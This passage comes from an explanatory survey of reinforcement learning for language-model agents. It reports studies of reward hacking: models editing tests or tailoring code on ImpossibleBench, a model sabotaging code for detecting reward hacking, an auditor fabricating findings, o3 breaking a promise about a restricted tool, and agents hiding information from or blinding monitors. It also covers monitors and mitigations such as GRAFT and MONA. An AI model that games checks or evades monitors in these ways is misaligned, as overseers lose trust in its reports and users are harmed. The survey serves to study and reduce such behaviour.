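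They tested the method with GRPO, GiGPO and PPO, on two model sizes and two environments. Success rose in all 12 comparisons, by 1.6 to 12.0 points. The next table shows the most informative ablation, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop with GRPO, averaged over three runs.

| Where the additional attempts came from | Success |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 65.1% |
| The agent's own earlier attempts | 57.0% |
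| A copy trained on the outcome reward | 64.1% |
| A copy trained on the dense reward | 70.6% |

Training a copy roughly doubles the number of updates, but the reported 150 training steps include only the final agent's. The third row controls for this, because its copy received the same additional training and brought no improvement. The dense reward scored 6.5 points higher than this control, but scores varied by four or five points between runs, so with three runs the result is only suggestive.

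The choice of attempts had the largest effect in the ablations. Success fell to 12.8% when the trainer picked the copy's attempts at random instead of taking the most successful ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many failures among early attempts, which destabilize training when they come from a different policy.

### TextWorld: the benefit depends on the algorithm

RSPO's average gain was largest with PPO (6.6 points), followed by GRPO (4.9) and GiGPO (3.6). GiGPO already compares individual steps, so a dense reward may add less to it.

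Wang and Ammanabrolu studied this dependence in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The agent moves between rooms and handles objects by writing commands, without a list of permitted commands to choose from. The researchers can set the number of rooms and objects and the length of the quest, and the smallest games can be solved in four steps. They varied how often the agent received a reward and which algorithm they used to train it.

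More frequent rewards sped up learning, but the agent's performance and the stability of training depended heavily on the algorithm. One plausible reason is that PPO can use a reward at the turn where it arrives, while RLOO, in its usual form, uses only each attempt's total reward. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that developers have to tune the frequency of rewards for each algorithm, so a dense reward that helps with PPO needs retesting before use with RLOO or GRPO.

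## Agents that pass the success check without doing the task

Reinforcement learning makes an agent better at whatever the success check measures. If the check and the task differ, the agent can earn a full outcome reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Anthropic gives an old example from a boat-racing video game in which the reward came from checkpoints along the course. The trained program circled the same checkpoints endlessly and never finished the race.

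Service agents can also pass the success check without doing the whole task. If a program checks only changes to the database, an agent that doesn't ask the customer to confirm a cancellation gets the same reward as one that does. Tan and colleagues' agents started to skip this question.

A check can also reject correct work, for example when a repair agent gives a new function a different name from the one the developers' tests use. Both kinds of error are bugs in the check, and a developer who finds them can fix them. It's harder to correct a model that has learned to look for gaps between what a check accepts and what the task requires, because it may do the same with checks that nobody has examined yet.

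### Tests that contradict the task

You normally can't tell from a passing score whether the agent did the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gets around this by altering tests so that correct code fails them. In the earlier example of a shop that accepts returns up to day 30, an altered test would require the program to refuse a return on day 30. Any code that passes must then break the stated rule, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats.

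The researchers used a language model to alter tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. One version changes a single expected result. The other keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the two contradict each other. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the developers' patch and an empty patch against each altered task, and discarded the task if either passed.

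The models were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. They could still edit the test files and had up to ten submissions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short problems with one altered result. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that produced the expected results without following the specification.

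The table shows how much the set-up mattered. All the figures are for tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
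| Option to flag the task for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still tailor code to them. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across models on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

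*ImpossibleBench* tests models that have already been trained, so it can't show which part of their training led them to cheat. A pass also doesn't prove that a model intended to deceive, since it might have read the altered test as a late change in the requirements. The flag's large effect on the two OpenAI models suggests that they often cheated because they had no other way to end the task.

### How training spreads an exploit

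Contradictory tests do more harm in training than in a benchmark because they train the agent to cheat. If no correct solution can pass a task's tests and one of eight attempts passes by cheating, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, including any that stopped and reported the fault. Cheating earns a smaller advantage on a task that the agent can often do properly. If four of the eight attempts succeed honestly and one cheats, all five get +0.77.

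This is a strong reason to remove faulty tasks before training, as Golubev and colleagues did with their software tasks. It also makes Princeton's list, which identifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, more worrying, because if the recorded answer breaks the airline's policy, only agents that break the policy earn the reward.

An exploit also has to occur before training can reinforce it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to describe how a behavior spreads under GRPO. Let f be the share of attempts that show the behavior, and let g be the number of standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. Its log-odds, log(f / (1 − f)), then grow at a rate of about

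2κη · g · f · (1 − f)

where κ and η set the size of the updates. For the same g, growth is 250 times as fast when half of the attempts show the behavior as when one in a thousand does. If g stays constant, an exploit that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common. A short training run can therefore look clean while a longer one with the same faulty check does not. The report's researchers found that frequency after fine-tuning and advantage under the reward together gave more accurate predictions of how behaviors would change.

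In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to question another model over multiple turns and find out whether it has a hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded the agent for how concerning its findings were, then used a pass-or-fail reward on models with a planted behavior. The agent learned to game both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established.

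A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model was harder for the agent to exploit. Rosu and Wang also had to train the agent on models with nothing to find, because otherwise it raised too many false alarms. When such cases made up half of the training, the agent's audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

Developers can also run a monitor during training and penalize the exploits it detects. Language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on *ImpossibleBench*'s short problems but only 42–65% on its SWE-bench tasks. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of exploits, and the reward is 1 for an undetected exploit and 0 for a detected one. On a task with no honest solution, cheating then earns 0.4 on average, while honest work earns 0. If the reward for a detected exploit is −1 instead, the average for cheating falls to −0.2. But the kinds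 of exploit that the monitor always misses still earn the full reward, so they can become more common as the others disappear.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT. When a monitor detects an exploit, GRAFT confines the resulting updates to a separate set of weights, which the trainer removes afterwards. In small models with simple monitors, removing those weights could prevent even exploits that the monitors had missed, and the models still learned the intended task.

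### From cheating on tests to wider misbehavior

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that training a model in which it learns to cheat on coding tests can also lead it to misbehave in other ways. They started with a model that had only been through general pretraining and taught it about ways to cheat, either through synthetic documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, focusing on tasks they knew a model could exploit.

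The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also started to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misbehavior persisted when it worked as an agent.

Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehavior, and so did more varied safety training. In a third remedy, called inoculation prompting, the researchers changed the training instructions to say that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75–90%.

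In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) propose that a model rewarded for cheating comes to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. In their account, inoculation prompting narrows the gap between what the instructions ask for and what earns reward. They note that the technique is only a partial remedy and can still lead to undesirable behavior elsewhere.

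The study by MacDiarmid and colleagues shows that a faulty success check may cause harm well beyond the tasks it grades. However, they taught the model how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find such exploits by itself.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores the model. A model can cheat without reasoning about rewards, for example by always skipping difficult tests out of habit. A model driven only by reward-seeking may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior.

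To measure it, they change those beliefs, in a procedure that they also describe in a shorter article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026):

1. They write synthetic articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards one behavior while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
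3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behavior.

If the first copy shows the behavior in 80% of cases and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 50 points. A model that sides with the other authority has a negative gap. The comparison is necessary because documents about a coding style might make the model use that style more often just by drawing attention to it.

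One study tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
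|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, also tended to grow over the run. The gap stayed comparatively flat when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, so later versions didn't just absorb the documents better or become more obedient in general. The method also gave sensible results on models with known habits. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its grader gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points.

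The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the trend comes from a single training run. In the earlier o3 version, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because all of them made honesty more salient, so the 16-point gap is hard to interpret on its own. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Such training can therefore lead to reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

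Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, at a fixed amount of compute, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if 10,000 updates are split evenly over ten environments, at most 1,000 of them can reinforce an exploit that works in only one environment. With 1,000 environments, at most ten can. In both cases, all 10,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards.

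A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still come to dominate if training is diverse enough.

Developers add environments partly so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing the quirks of one success check. This should make narrow exploits less common, but if the prediction holds, it can also favor reward-seeking, which works across environments. Doing the task honestly also works across environments, and it earns as much as reward-seeking when every check is accurate, so variety alone favors neither. Faulty checks let reward-seeking earn more, which makes accurate checks more important when environments are varied.

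### Is action matching safer?

An action-matching reward gives an agent little reason to discover new exploits. If the recorded expert never tampered with a test, tampering with one earns few points. In offline training, the agent's actions are never executed, so there is no final success check to exploit. Training on recorded histories also keeps the agent away from unusual situations where it might find an exploit by chance.

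This protection depends on clean recordings, but developers often choose recordings because they passed a success check. Suppose 10% of tasks have tests that only cheating can pass, and the expert model cheats on half of them. If it honestly solves 60% of the other tasks, about 8% of the passing runs contain cheating (5 of every 59). Fine-tuning and action matching would both teach the new model to copy that cheating. They also pass on less deliberate faults. For example, if a recorded clerk habitually cancels orders without asking for confirmation, a matching reward penalizes an agent that asks.

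An agent can also earn a high matching score without doing the task, as ToolRL's reward for cancelling the wrong order and the falling success of the *UI-Venus-1.5* agents showed. These failures are usually less alarming than sabotage, but cancelling the wrong order harms the customer even if the agent's actions nearly match a clerk's.

Combining the two rewards doesn't solve the problem either. An exploit that passes the check gets the same success score as a valid solution by an unusual route, and it may match the reference just as poorly. When it does, no formula that uses only these two scores can separate them. If matching has enough weight to rank the exploit below an honest failed attempt, the valid solution ranks below that attempt too. Rewarding matching only after success keeps the valid solution above failed attempts, but the exploit also earns its full reward. The trainer needs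 other evidence, such as a better check or an overseer who can recognize what the agent is doing.

Rewarding an agent for matching an expert's actions discourages it from doing anything the expert didn't do. This discourages exploits, but it also limits improvement because the agent is discouraged from trying methods better than the expert's.

### MONA: an overseer's approval instead of later results

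*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses exploits that need at least two steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get. The early action can look harmless, so a person or monitor may not notice the problem until the agent has already benefited, if at all. In MONA, an overseer rewards each step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an action with the rewards that come later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, leaves those out and credits the action at turn t only with

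rₜ + approvalₜ

where rₜ is the reward at that turn and approvalₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps whose future value the overseer recognizes. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written program, and may spend a long time on each judgment. They must not base approval on what actually happened after the action, because that would bring the later rewards back in.

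In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, partly graded by its own tests. The first step earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, with no credit for how much they covered. Here is how the two objectives would treat the first step, with invented numbers:

| Tests the model writes | Reward now | Later reward for code | Approval | Ordinary total, no discounting | MONA total |
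|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct but trivially easy | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were too easy to expose bad code. Its measured reward rose, but its code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward and wrote code that did better on the separate tests. The result held over ten runs of each method.

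Farquhar and colleagues also tested simulated loan decisions and a grid game. Ordinary training taught the loan model to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes to evade a monitor, and it taught the game agent to block a camera so that it could score twice. MONA avoided the multi-step exploit in both, and imperfect approval was often good enough. Such exploits could return when approval depended on observed results.

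Unlike matching, approval needs no recording. In the shop example, an overseer can approve of opening order 4412 first, since that plainly leads toward the cancellation, even though the clerk began with the customer lookup. The overseer can also refuse any credit for cancelling order 4421, the wrong one. Step-by-step matching on recordings is short-sighted in the same way as MONA, but it rewards only what one person once did.

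Most of the methods for dividing credit among turns break MONA's rule. GiGPO compares what followed each action, and TRACE measures what each search returned. The judge in Tan and colleagues' experiment read the whole conversation before scoring any turn. These methods use observed consequences to teach an agent which steps helped, but the same information can reinforce the early steps of an exploit. MONA does not use that information, so it has to rely on the overseer's foresight instead.

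MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. If one command edits a test file and the overseer misses it, the agent still earns the reward. The agent no longer gains from setting up rewards for later turns, but it still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer. The method also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model that learned to cheat earlier could keep cheating.

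MONA can lower performance when the overseer doesn't understand a good strategy. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer who judged moves before seeing the result would have discouraged it. This would have had no benefit, because the final result in Go is a perfect success check. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of that time with MONA because the risks from those systems were still limited. They proposed it for future agents whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.
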